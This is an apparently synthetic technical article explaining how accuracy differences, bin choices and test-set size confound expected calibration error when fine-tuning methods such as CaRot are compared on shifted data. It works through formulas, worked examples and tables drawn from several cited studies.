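# Separating accuracy gains from calibration gains when fine-tuning methods are compared under distribution shift

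## Fine-tuning, distribution shift and the measurement of calibration

Calibration is the agreement between the probability a classifier assigns to its answers and the share of those answers that are right. If a well-calibrated neural network labels a hundred images "school bus" with probability 0.7, about seventy of them should be school buses. Researchers who adapt large pretrained networks to particular tasks often report that a new method improves both accuracy and calibration, even on data unlike the training data. But the usual measure of calibration is also affected by other things, including accuracy, so a correctly computed improvement may not mean that the network's probabilities have become more trustworthy.

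### Pretraining, fine-tuning and shifted data

Most current classifiers start as general-purpose models pretrained on a very large and varied body of data. Much of this literature relies on CLIP, an OpenAI image model pretrained on images and their captions. Because that training links images to text, CLIP can classify images without further training. It compares an image with a line of text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the closest match. Researchers call this zero-shot classification.

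Fine-tuning continues a network's training on a smaller, labelled dataset for one task. Standard fine-tuning adjusts every weight to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label, averaged over the training examples.

In-domain data comes from the distribution the model was fine-tuned on. Shifted data is for the same task but comes from a different distribution; papers often call it out-of-distribution, or OOD. The standard example is ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Its shifted counterparts include ImageNet-Sketch (sketches of the same classes), ImageNet-R (cartoons, sculptures and other renditions) and ImageNet-V2 (new photographs, collected by the original procedure). With language models, researchers often fine-tune on one question-answering dataset and test on another. Xie, Tang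 and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, fine-tuned Llama3-8B, a language model from Meta, on the multiple-choice science questions of ARC-Easy and then tested it on CommonsenseQA, which asks about everyday knowledge. Accuracy was 92.8% on ARC-Easy and 72.1% on CommonsenseQA.

Some of that loss is unavoidable, since the new data may be harder, but fine-tuning can add to it. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares fine-tuning with linear probing, which freezes the pretrained layers and trains only the last one, the "head" that turns internal features into class scores. Averaged over the paper's benchmarks, fine-tuning had higher accuracy than probing in-domain (85% against 83%) but lower accuracy on shifted data (59% against 66%). On ImageNet-Sketch it scored 40.5%, against 46.4%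 for probing. Fine-tuning was more accurate on only two of the ten shifted datasets, ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.1, both of which closely replicate the original data.

Kumar and colleagues attribute the loss to distorted features. The head starts from random values, so it is badly wrong at first, and training corrects the head and the features at the same time. The corrections change the features only along directions that occur in the training inputs. (In the two-layer linear network for which they prove the result, the gradient for the feature layer is exactly zero along any direction orthogonal to the training data.) The features of in-domain inputs therefore move, while those of unfamiliar inputs change less. The head ends up fitted to the moved features and performs poorly on the unfamiliar ones. Real networks showed the predicted pattern, though the difference was small. On one animal-classification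 benchmark, fine-tuning moved in-domain features by an average distance of 0.0188 and shifted ones by 0.0167. The explanation also depends on good pretrained features. With weaker ones, fine-tuning could beat the probe on shifted data too.

Standard fine-tuning can cause large drift in a model's representations. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarity of 0.40 between CLIP's image representations before and after standard fine-tuning, where 1 means the same geometry. Robust fine-tuning methods are designed to keep the pretrained model's performance on shifted data while still improving in-domain performance, for instance by training the head first, averaging the new weights with the old, or penalising drift.

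### Confidence and calibration

For each input, a classifier computes one real number per possible answer, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

The model's answer $\hat{y}$ is the class with the highest probability, and its confidence $\hat{p}$ is that probability. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 for a three-way question give probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the model picks the first answer with confidence 0.84.

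A model has perfect top-label calibration if, for every value $p$, a fraction $p$ of the answers it gives with confidence $p$ are correct:

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p$$

If a model has top-label calibration, 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 should be right. "Top-label" means that only the probability of the chosen answer counts. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga et al., 2021) describes this as a slightly weaker but more practical condition than calibration of the full set of probabilities, and papers on fine-tuning generally adopt it too.

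A finite test set usually has few predictions at exactly 0.8, so one sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares accuracy with confidence in each bin. A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence (the model is right less often than its probabilities imply), and points above it show underconfidence. The diagram does not show how many predictions fall in each bin, so a point far from the diagonal may represent only a few examples.

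Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number and takes the bin sizes into account. With $n$ predictions in $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

where $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of correct answers in the bin and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is the mean confidence there. Take a toy test set of 100 predictions, none with confidence below 0.4:

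| Confidence bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Absolute gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.11, or 11 percentage points. Over the whole set, mean confidence is 0.78 and accuracy is 0.69, so the confidence gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) is 0.09. The gap is smaller than the ECE because the model is underconfident in the lowest bin, which offsets part of its overconfidence in the other two. ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's gap, so errors in different bins cannot offset each other. Errors within a single bin still can, which is one reason the choice of bins affects the result.

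An ECE of 0.11 does not show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. A low ECE also does not make the probabilities useful. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) that a model that ignores its input and always returns the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated, yet its predictions give no information about any particular input.

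### How networks came to look overconfident

Current interest in calibration dates from 2017, when Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that modern networks were much too confident. Their 110-layer image classifier had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5 points on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Their proposed explanation, which is also relevant to fine-tuning, is that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the loss further by raising its confidence. In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues showed that accuracy and calibration both worsen as test images become more distorted.

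Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 image classifiers on eight tasks. Those fine-tuned from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, on both in-domain and shifted data. Fine-tuning can still produce overconfidence. Xie and colleagues found that ECE reaches its minimum early in fine-tuning, then rises while accuracy barely improves. For language models, they trained small added matrices instead of all the weights, as is common. Their conventionally fine-tuned Llama3-8B had an ECE of 6.5 points on ARC-Easy and 25.4 on the new questions from CommonsenseQA. Accuracy was 21 points lower on CommonsenseQA, so the 19-point rise in ECE is roughly what one would expect if the model's confidence stayed the same while its accuracy fell.

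### Temperature scaling

The commonest remedy, which Guo and colleagues introduced for this purpose, is to divide all the logits by a single positive number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax. The new confidence is

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{\exp(z_k / T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j / T)}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 brings the probabilities closer together and lowers confidence, while a temperature below 1 raises it. With $T = 2$, the logits 3, 1 and 0 become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and confidence in the first answer falls from 0.84 to 0.63. The same $T$ applies to every input, and it is the value that minimizes cross-entropy loss on held-out in-domain data. Finding it takes a fraction of a second on ordinary hardware.

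Dividing all the logits for an input by the same positive number $T$ does not change their order, so the model's ranking of the possible answers, its chosen answer and its accuracy all stay the same. The ranking of different inputs by confidence can change, however. With more than two classes, confidence depends on all the logits, so two inputs can swap places as $T$ changes.

Temperature scaling is a crude adjustment, but it cut the in-domain ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5 percentage points to 1.3. Ovadia and colleagues found that a temperature fitted in-domain does not guarantee calibration on shifted data, and in one satellite-image test in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) it left ECE under heavy cloud at 40 points. Temperature scaling is also useful for comparing models. Minderer and colleagues argue that it normalises each model's overall level of confidence, which removes a primary confounder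 that can hide real differences in calibration.

### One pair of models

In *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Oh, Lim and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the same CLIP model on ImageNet in several ways, including their own robust method, CaRot. They measured accuracy and ECE on ImageNet and five shifted datasets. These were the three described above, ImageNet-A (images selected to be hard for an older network) and ObjectNet (objects in unusual poses and settings). The shifted columns below are averages over those five. All figures are percentages, and the ECE is raw, meaning it was measured on the models as trained.

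| Model | In-domain accuracy | In-domain ECE | Shifted accuracy | Shifted ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP before fine-tuning | 68.3 | 5.7 | 58.4 | 7.4 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.5 | 8.8 | 57.5 | 21.9 |
| CaRot | 83.1 | 4.7 | 62.6 | 7.9 |

On shifted data, CaRot is 5 points more accurate than standard fine-tuning and its ECE is 14 points lower. The lower ECE could have several causes, alone or together, so these may not be two separate improvements.

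CaRot gives more right answers, and that alone could lower its ECE. If a model is overconfident, each additional correct answer narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even when no probability changes. Minderer and colleagues found that accuracy and calibration were strongly correlated on shifted data across a large collection of image models, so some link is expected. Five points of accuracy could account for about five points of the ECE reduction, leaving nine unexplained. The first two rows of the table also show that accuracy doesn't explain every difference in ECE. Standard fine-tuning changes CLIP's accuracy on shifted data by at most a point but changes its ECE by more than 14.

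CaRot may also be less confident everywhere. If a model is overconfident on shifted data, moderately lowering its confidence on all inputs will reduce its ECE, even if the model is no better at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones. This is plausible for CaRot because Oh and colleagues included a training term to curb overconfidence. The overall level of confidence can also make a model look robust. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that ConvNeXt and two other recent architectures were underconfident on ImageNet, and that their ECE fell by 2 to 4 points on the harder ImageNet-V2 because accuracy dropped towards a confidence that was too low to start with. Roschewitz and colleagues likewise report a frequent trade-off in which calibration improves under shift but worsens in-domain, as one would expect if much of the gain came from lower confidence.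 Such a gain is real, but rescaling the standard model's confidence with a single parameter could produce a similar one.

ECE is also subject to measurement error, because it is estimated from a finite sample and depends on how the analyst draws the bins. Minderer and colleagues show that the estimate has a bias that varies with the model's accuracy, and that changing the number of bins can reverse the apparent relation between accuracy and calibration. An artefact of 14 points seems unlikely, but CaRot's lead over the next-best fine-tuning method in the same experiments was 1.2 points, which is small enough to be suspect.

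Finally, CaRot's confidence may track correctness better under shift. Its average confidence would then fall from photographs to sketches about as much as its accuracy does, and it would fall most on the images the model gets wrong. Most readers will take "better calibrated on shifted data" to mean this, and someone who sends low-confidence cases to a human reviewer needs it.

Raw accuracy and ECE are not enough to determine how much of the difference in ECE between fine-tuning methods under distribution shift comes from accuracy, from in-domain miscalibration that a temperature could correct, or from how well calibration holds up under the shift. To isolate the last of these, a comparison has to use models with equal accuracy on the shifted data, fit a temperature in-domain for each model, and estimate ECE precisely enough that the remaining difference exceeds the measurement error.

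## How accuracy enters expected calibration error

Accuracy affects ECE through the confidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. ECE is always at least the absolute value of this gap. If a model is overconfident in every bin, ECE equals the gap, so raising accuracy without changing confidence lowers ECE by the same amount.

### ECE is at least as large as the confidence gap

Let $c_i$ be the model's confidence in its answer to input $i$, and let $z_i$ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the definition of ECE, each bin's weight $|B_m|/n$ multiplies the difference between two averages over the same $|B_m|$ predictions. The bin size cancels, which leaves

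$$\mathrm{ECE} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \Bigl| \sum_{i \in B_m} (c_i - z_i) \Bigr|$$

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, write ECE this way. A sum of absolute values is never smaller than the absolute value of the sum (the triangle inequality), so

$$\mathrm{ECE} \;\ge\; \Bigl| \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - z_i) \Bigr| = \bigl| \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy} \bigr|$$

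Expected calibration error (ECE) is at least as large as the gap between a model's accuracy and its mean confidence. The two are equal when the model is overconfident in every bin or underconfident in every bin, because then nothing cancels when the bins are added together. The bound holds for any choice of bins. A single bin covering all predictions gives an ECE equal to the gap, and splitting that bin never lowers ECE.

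Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2019), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, prove the same bound in terms of a model's confidence in its wrong answers and how far its confidence in its right answers falls below 1. At confidence 0.7, a wrong answer adds 0.7 to the sum and a right answer subtracts 0.3. So if a better model corrects a wrong answer without changing its confidence, the sum falls by 1, whatever the confidence was.

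How far ECE exceeds the gap depends on how much the bins disagree. Add up the weighted gaps of the overconfident bins and call the total $O$. Do the same for the underconfident bins, ignoring the minus signs, and call that total $U$. ECE is $O + U$ and the confidence gap is $O - U$, so

$$\mathrm{ECE} = |O - U| + 2\min(O, U)$$

The toy test set in the previous section had $O = 0.10$ and $U = 0.01$, so its gap was 0.09 and its ECE was 0.11.

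Published figures include cases where the equality holds and cases where it fails. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked eleven language models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and an age they had already reached. The models also stated the probability that the guess would fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Accuracy here is the average actual probability that a guess was right, calculated from US life tables. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

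| Model | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Confidence gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 53.5 | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.6 | 53.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8 | 54.5 | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8 | 54.0 | −4.2 | 6.3 |
| GPT-o3 | 54.1 | 54.2 | −0.1 | 2.9 |

For the first two models, ECE equals the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. GPT-o3's mean confidence almost exactly matches its accuracy, but its ECE is 2.9 points because it is overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others by nearly equal amounts.

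### When an overconfident model becomes more accurate

Take two models that are overconfident in every bin on the same test set. Each has an ECE equal to its mean confidence minus its accuracy, so the difference between them is

$$\Delta \mathrm{ECE} = \Delta\,\text{mean confidence} - \Delta\,\text{accuracy}$$

Suppose standard fine-tuning gives 58% accuracy on shifted data and a robust method gives 63%, and both models average 75% confidence. ECE is 17 points for the first and 12 for the second. A paper could report five-point gains in both accuracy and calibration, but the calibration gain comes entirely from the accuracy gain because average confidence is the same.

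In the simplest case, a model gives every answer the same confidence $q$. All its predictions then fall in one bin, and its ECE is $|q - a|$, where $a$ is its accuracy. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) uses this case to introduce the problem. If two models both give every answer 100% confidence, the more accurate one automatically has the lower ECE.

Real models can come close to this. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* that language models' confidence was fairly insensitive to task difficulty and only weakly correlated with accuracy. The fine-tuned Llama3-8B in the previous section is another example. Accuracy plus ECE equals mean confidence for a model that is overconfident in every bin, and is an upper limit on mean confidence for any other model. For Llama3-8B the sum is 99.3% in-domain and 97.5% on the shifted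 questions, so its mean confidence fell by only about 2 points.

By the same sum, mean confidence on shifted data is 79.4% for standard fine-tuning and 70.5% for CaRot, or lower still for CaRot if it is underconfident in some bins. Lower overall confidence therefore explains the nine points of CaRot's ECE advantage that accuracy does not, or is at least the first part of the explanation.

Confidence usually does differ between right and wrong answers, which weakens the effect of accuracy without removing it. Yang and colleagues prove a more general version for two models whose confidence is distributed identically on right answers, with mean $\mu_1$, and identically on wrong answers, with mean $\mu_0$. The models differ only in how often they are right. If both are overconfident in every bin, then

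$$\mathrm{ECE}_A - \mathrm{ECE}_B = (a_B - a_A)(1 - \mu_1 + \mu_0)$$

If mean confidence is 0.85 on right answers and 0.65 on wrong ones, the second factor is 1 − (0.85 − 0.65) = 0.8, so five extra points of accuracy lower ECE by four. The reduction is not the full five points because the more accurate model has more right answers, which raises its mean confidence by one point. The better a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, the less a change in accuracy alone changes its ECE.

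Accuracy gains do not always lower ECE, because training can raise confidence faster than accuracy. When Wenger and colleagues trained a small network on images of handwritten digits, its test accuracy kept improving, but its test ECE began to rise after 20 passes through the training set.

### Underconfident models and bins of mixed sign

For a model that is underconfident in every bin, ECE is accuracy minus mean confidence, so at the same mean confidence, higher accuracy raises ECE. If two models average 75% confidence and are right 80% and 85% of the time, their ECEs are 5 and 10 points, and the more accurate model looks worse. A method can also move a model from overconfident to underconfident. At 75% confidence, an improvement from 70% to 82% accuracy raises ECE from 5 points to 7. Hekler and colleagues found the same effect in the other direction, with ECE falling when underconfident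 image models were tested on harder data.

The same model can be overconfident on hard data and underconfident on easy data. On the hardest questions in Michael and colleagues' test, where the guess had to be within one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average and had a 9.6% chance of being right. On the easiest, with a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5% and had a 92.0% chance. Accuracy rose by 82 points and confidence by only 46. Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect, and Michael and colleagues favour the explanation that difficulty affects accuracy more directly than confidence. Shifted data is usually harder than in-domain data, so one would expect most fine-tuned models to be overconfident on it. But a comparison that averages several shifted datasets may include easy ones, such as ImageNet-V2, on which some of the models are underconfident.

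When a model is overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others, the effect of an accuracy gain on ECE depends on where the extra correct answers fall. With confidences held fixed, each answer that turns from wrong to right lowers ECE by $1/n$ if its bin is overconfident and raises it by $1/n$ if its bin is underconfident, as long as the bin doesn't switch between the two. A five-point gain in accuracy can therefore lower ECE by five points, raise it by five, or leave it unchanged. Subtracting the accuracy gain from the ECE gain, as in the CaRot example, is valid only when the models are overconfident in every bin, and readers can check this only if the paper reports reliability diagrams or at least mean confidence.

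### The correlation between accuracy and ECE

Yang and colleagues also looked for the effect in language models, comparing eight pairs of models or settings. Three pairs set a small model against a large one from the same family, such as Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In the other five, the same model ran with extended reasoning on or off, or set high or low. Each pair answered questions from five datasets, two of factual knowledge and three of reasoning, giving 40 combinations of pair and dataset. For each combination, they subtracted the weaker model's accuracy and raw ECE from the stronger model's. The correlation between the two differences was −0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.81 to −0.45. The larger the stronger model's accuracy advantage, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the weaker model's.

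This is good evidence that confidence did not rise in step with accuracy. If it had, ECE would have stayed about the same from the weaker model to the stronger. But the correlation cannot show how much of any ECE difference comes from accuracy. Part of the relation is arithmetic, since accuracy is one of the two terms in the ECE of an overconfident model. If mean confidence were unrelated to accuracy and varied just as widely from one combination to the next, the identity above would produce a correlation of $-1/\sqrt{2}$, or about −0.71, which is close to what Yang and colleagues found. The same correlation could also arise if stronger models were better at judging their own answers.

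Two of the pairs, both from the factual question set FreshQA, show how much the cases differ. In both, the models stated their confidence as a number from 0 to 100. The implied confidence is accuracy plus ECE, which assumes overconfidence in every bin.

| Pair | Accuracy | Raw ECE | Implied mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | 32.1 to 49.3 | 50.7 to 32.9 | 82.8 to 82.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off to on | 31.3 to 41.6 | 37.6 to 52.8 | 68.9 to 94.4 |

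The Llama pair matches the constant-confidence example almost exactly. The larger model is 17 points more accurate than the smaller one and its ECE is 18 points lower, while their confidence is nearly the same. Reasoning made Qwen3 more accurate and much more confident, and its ECE rose by 15 points.

Whether the more accurate model has the lower raw ECE also depends on how confidence is measured. Besides stated confidence, Yang and colleagues used the probability the model assigned to "true" when asked about its own answer, and the share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the first. When they measured confidence by this agreement, the more accurate model had the higher raw ECE in five of the seven FreshQA pairs for which they list full results, and in three of seven on TriviaQA, another set of factual questions.

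The reported interval matches the standard formula for 40 independent points, but these points are not independent. The five datasets recur in every pair, and the same two GPT-OSS configurations appear in more than one pair, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. None of the pairs compared two ways of fine-tuning one model, or in-domain with shifted data, so the size of the correlation does not carry over to robust fine-tuning, although the identity still holds there because it is arithmetic.

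An earlier experiment by Si, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Re-Examining Calibration*, isolates accuracy more cleanly. They resampled one question-answering system's predictions so that 10%, 50% or 90% were right. Resampling changes the proportions of right and wrong answers but not the confidence within each group, as in Yang and colleagues' proof. Before recalibration, ECE fell as accuracy rose, even though the system itself was unchanged.

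### Is accuracy a confounder?

From results like these Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy confounds comparisons of ECE. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A measure that ranks methods by calibration should not move when the only thing that changes is how often the model is right.
2. If a model is overconfident, its ECE falls when it is right more often, even if it assigns confidence exactly as before.
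3. The methods under comparison differ in accuracy, and they are overconfident on the test data.
4. So a difference in ECE between them partly reflects accuracy, and a lower ECE does not establish that a method is better calibrated.

Step 2 is a theorem under the conditions given above. One can check step 3 for each comparison, and it often holds on shifted data. The disagreement is about step 1, which Si and colleagues adopt as a property that any ideal calibration metric should have.

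An obvious objection is that step 1 contradicts the definition of calibration. Under that definition, a model with 75% confidence and 58% accuracy can become calibrated equally well by lowering its confidence to 58% or by raising its accuracy to 75%. If accuracy rises to 75%, the probabilities are correct, and it seems wrong to deny that calibration has improved just because accuracy changed rather than confidence. On this view, ECE should reward accuracy.

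The word "confounder" also fits badly here. A confounder influences both the treatment and the outcome. If doctors give a drug mainly to younger patients, age confounds the comparison with untreated patients. Yang and colleagues explicitly compare the choice of model to a treatment and correctness to a confounder. But the choice of model affects correctness, not the reverse, and correctness in turn affects ECE. That makes accuracy a mediator, a step on the path from cause to effect, as lower blood pressure is a step between a drug and fewer strokes. (Yang and colleagues describe some of the calibration gains from reasoning as "mediated by improved answer accuracy".) A researcher can usefully adjust for blood pressure to learn whether the drug also prevents strokes in some other way, but it would be a mistake to report the adjusted figure as the drug's whole effect.

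Yang and colleagues compare models on subsets or reweighted samples with equal accuracy. These comparisons are best understood as adjustments that estimate the part of a calibration difference not explained by accuracy, rather than as corrections of an error in raw ECE.

### Two questions behind the dispute

The two sides are mostly answering different questions. One is whether users can rely on a model's probabilities on a given dataset, and for that it doesn't matter why confidence and accuracy agree. In the numerical example, someone who relies on a stated 75% and plans for 25 mistakes in every 100 answers will get 42 with the first model and 37 with the second. The second model's probabilities are less misleading, so it should have the lower raw ECE.

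But the second model gets this credit on only one dataset. If its confidence stays at 75% for every input, its ECE on another dataset depends entirely on its accuracy there. Si and colleagues tested a similar baseline that gives every answer the same confidence, equal to the system's accuracy on held-out in-domain questions. It had the lowest ECE of all the methods they tested, at 2.0 points in-domain and 11.3 on shifted questions from HotpotQA. The shifted figure is close to the 10.7-point drop in accuracy between the two datasets.

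Fine-tuning can lower ECE without making the model's confidence a better guide to which of its answers are right. A constant confidence gives no information about which answers are right, however low its ECE. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) replaced every confidence of a pretrained image classifier with a single number, the model's accuracy on 10,000 held-out ImageNet images. On the other 40,000 images, ECE fell from 9.42 points to 0.18, far below the 2.59 that temperature scaling achieved. Accuracy stayed at 85.14%, so this would look like an excellent result in a paper that reported only accuracy and ECE.

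The ECE figures and the identity are not enough to answer the second question in the 58% and 63% example. If every answer has confidence 0.75, the robust method has improved only accuracy. But the identity uses only mean confidence, and two models that both average 75% may spread their confidence very differently. The second model might give 0.95 to most of its right answers and much less to its wrong ones. Measures of refinement reflect this difference, as do scores such as the Brier score that combine refinement with calibration.

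A lower ECE also may not help people judge whether a system's answers are right. Si and colleagues showed 100 questions and a system's answers to 20 people, five in each of four conditions, and asked them to judge whether each answer was right. One group saw temperature-scaled confidence, with an ECE of 4.7 points. Another saw a score of 0 or 1, which depended on whether the system had given the same answer at several stages of its training. That score had an ECE of 33.1 points, seven times as high, but the group that saw it judged slightly better, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.58 against 0.54. With only five people per group, the difference in F1 could be due to chance, but the judgements showed no benefit from the much lower ECE.

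## Binning and sample size as sources of apparent differences

Wide bins make an estimated ECE too low, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel out. Small test sets make it too high, because accuracy and confidence within a bin differ by chance. This upward bias is usually larger for less accurate models, so two equally well-calibrated methods can get different ECEs.

### Equal-width and equal-mass bins

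Equal-width bins divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of the same length. Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of predictions, so their edges depend on the model. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) describes 15 equal-width bins, the setting Guo and colleagues used, as the most popular choice.

Equal-width and equal-mass binning differ most when a model is usually very confident. If 90% of a model's answers have confidence above 0.94, they all fall in the highest of the 15 equal-width bins, and the gap between average confidence and accuracy in that bin gets at least 90% of the weight in ECE. Equal-mass bins would spread the same answers over 13 or 14 bins.

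### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Suppose 100 predictions fall in a bin that runs from 0.8 to 1.0. The model gives 50 of them confidence 0.82 and gets 46 right, and it gives the other 50 confidence 0.98 and gets 44 right. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so the bin adds nothing to ECE. Splitting the bin at 0.9 would reveal that confidence is 10 points too low in the first group and 10 points too high in the second.

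Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, with unlimited data, the binned calibration error is never larger than the true error, because the absolute value of an average gap between confidence and accuracy cannot exceed the average of the absolute gaps. For any fixed set of bins, they construct a case where the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1.

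They also looked for hidden error in a real network, an ImageNet classifier with 64.3% accuracy. They recalibrated it on 20,000 images, chose equal-mass bins on another 5,000 and measured the error on the remaining 25,000. The error was about 2 points with 15 bins and at least twice that with more bins. Some of the increase could be noise, because measured ECE rises with the number of bins even for a perfectly calibrated model.

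Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, show that no calibration estimator is reliable for every possible model, however large the sample, because accuracy could fluctuate with confidence on a scale finer than the data can resolve. In practice, researchers assume that accuracy varies smoothly with confidence.

### The noise floor

Take a perfectly calibrated model and a bin of $m$ predictions, all with confidence $p$. Each answer is right with probability $p$, so the accuracy observed in the bin varies around $p$ with standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$. ECE uses the absolute gap, so deviations above and below $p$ both add to it. For a normal distribution centred on zero, the mean absolute value is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times the standard deviation. The expected gap in the bin is therefore about

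$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}} = \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{\pi m}}$$

ECE is the weighted average of the gaps, so the expected gap in one bin is also the expected ECE if all the bins have the same size and a similar $p$. With 1,000 test examples in 15 equal-mass bins, $m$ is about 67. A perfectly calibrated model then has an expected ECE of about 4.8 points if its confidence is near 0.6, and about 2.1 points if it is near 0.95. The less accurate model looks worse by 2.7 points, although neither has any calibration error. The term $p(1-p)$ is largest at 0.5, so this bias grows as accuracy falls towards 50% and shrinks below that.

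The floor, which is the ECE a perfectly calibrated model would show, is proportional to the square root of the ratio of bins to examples. Halving it takes four times as many examples or a quarter as many bins. *Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* (2026) derives the same formula and applies it to a network that infers the settings of a simulated queue, using 1,000 test cases. As the number of bins rose from 5 to 50, the measured ECE rose from 2.5 to 5.9 points and the floor rose from 1.9 to 5.6, so the floor accounted for most of the measured ECE at 5 bins and nearly all of it at 50.

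That paper also found that equal-mass bins gave a higher floor than equal-width bins, whereas Roelofs and colleagues found equal-mass bins consistently less biased. The difference may come partly from the error measure. Roelofs and colleagues squared the gaps, so each bin adds noise of $p(1-p)/n$, where $n$ is the size of the whole test set, however few predictions the bin holds. Nearly empty bins in the middle of the range, where $p(1-p)$ is largest, therefore raise the floor for equal-width binning as much as full bins there would. With absolute gaps, a nearly empty bin adds little, and other things being equal the floor is highest when all bins are equally full, as they are in equal-mass binning.

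Minderer and colleagues worked out the bias of the squared measure in more detail. Let $\alpha$ be the accuracy in a bin and $\delta$ the difference in mean confidence between its right and wrong answers. Apart from a term for the spread of confidence, each bin contributes $\alpha(1-\alpha)(1-2\delta)/n$. A model has a smaller bias if it is more accurate (above 50%) or if its confidence separates right from wrong answers better within a bin. The extra bias of less accurate models grows with the number of bins, which is why the number of bins could reverse the relation between accuracy and ECE in their data.

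### How much noise remains when a model is miscalibrated

If a bin's true gap is much larger than its sampling noise, the observed gap almost always has the right sign and the noise averages out, so the floor does not simply add to the true error. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) gives the formula for the mean absolute value of a normal variable with a nonzero mean. The table shows the results of this formula, in percentage points, for 15 equal-mass bins with a true accuracy of 0.6 in each.

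| True gap in every bin | Expected ECE, 1,000 examples | Expected ECE, 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

This noise raises low ECEs more than high ones, so it would, if anything, shrink a gap as large as CaRot's 14-point advantage over standard fine-tuning. Comparisons between two fairly well-calibrated methods are more at risk. On 1,000 examples, a method with a true calibration error of 3 points appears only 0.6 points worse than a perfectly calibrated one, and a difference in accuracy could easily outweigh that.

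### Why shifted test sets are more exposed

Shifted test sets are often smaller than in-domain ones, and models are usually less accurate on them. Both differences raise the binned calibration error that even a perfectly calibrated model would be expected to show. The ImageNet family is large by the standards of this literature, but Minderer and colleagues had 40,000 in-domain images for evaluation and only 7,500 in ImageNet-A.

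Studies also use different numbers of bins. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which tests language models as forecasters, uses 10, while Minderer and colleagues' 2021 study of 180 image models uses 100 equal-mass bins. The table gives the floor, in points, for a perfectly calibrated model with accuracy 0.6 in every bin, assuming equal-mass bins throughout.

| Test set | Examples | 10 bins | 15 bins | 100 bins |
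|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (evaluation part) | 40,000 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
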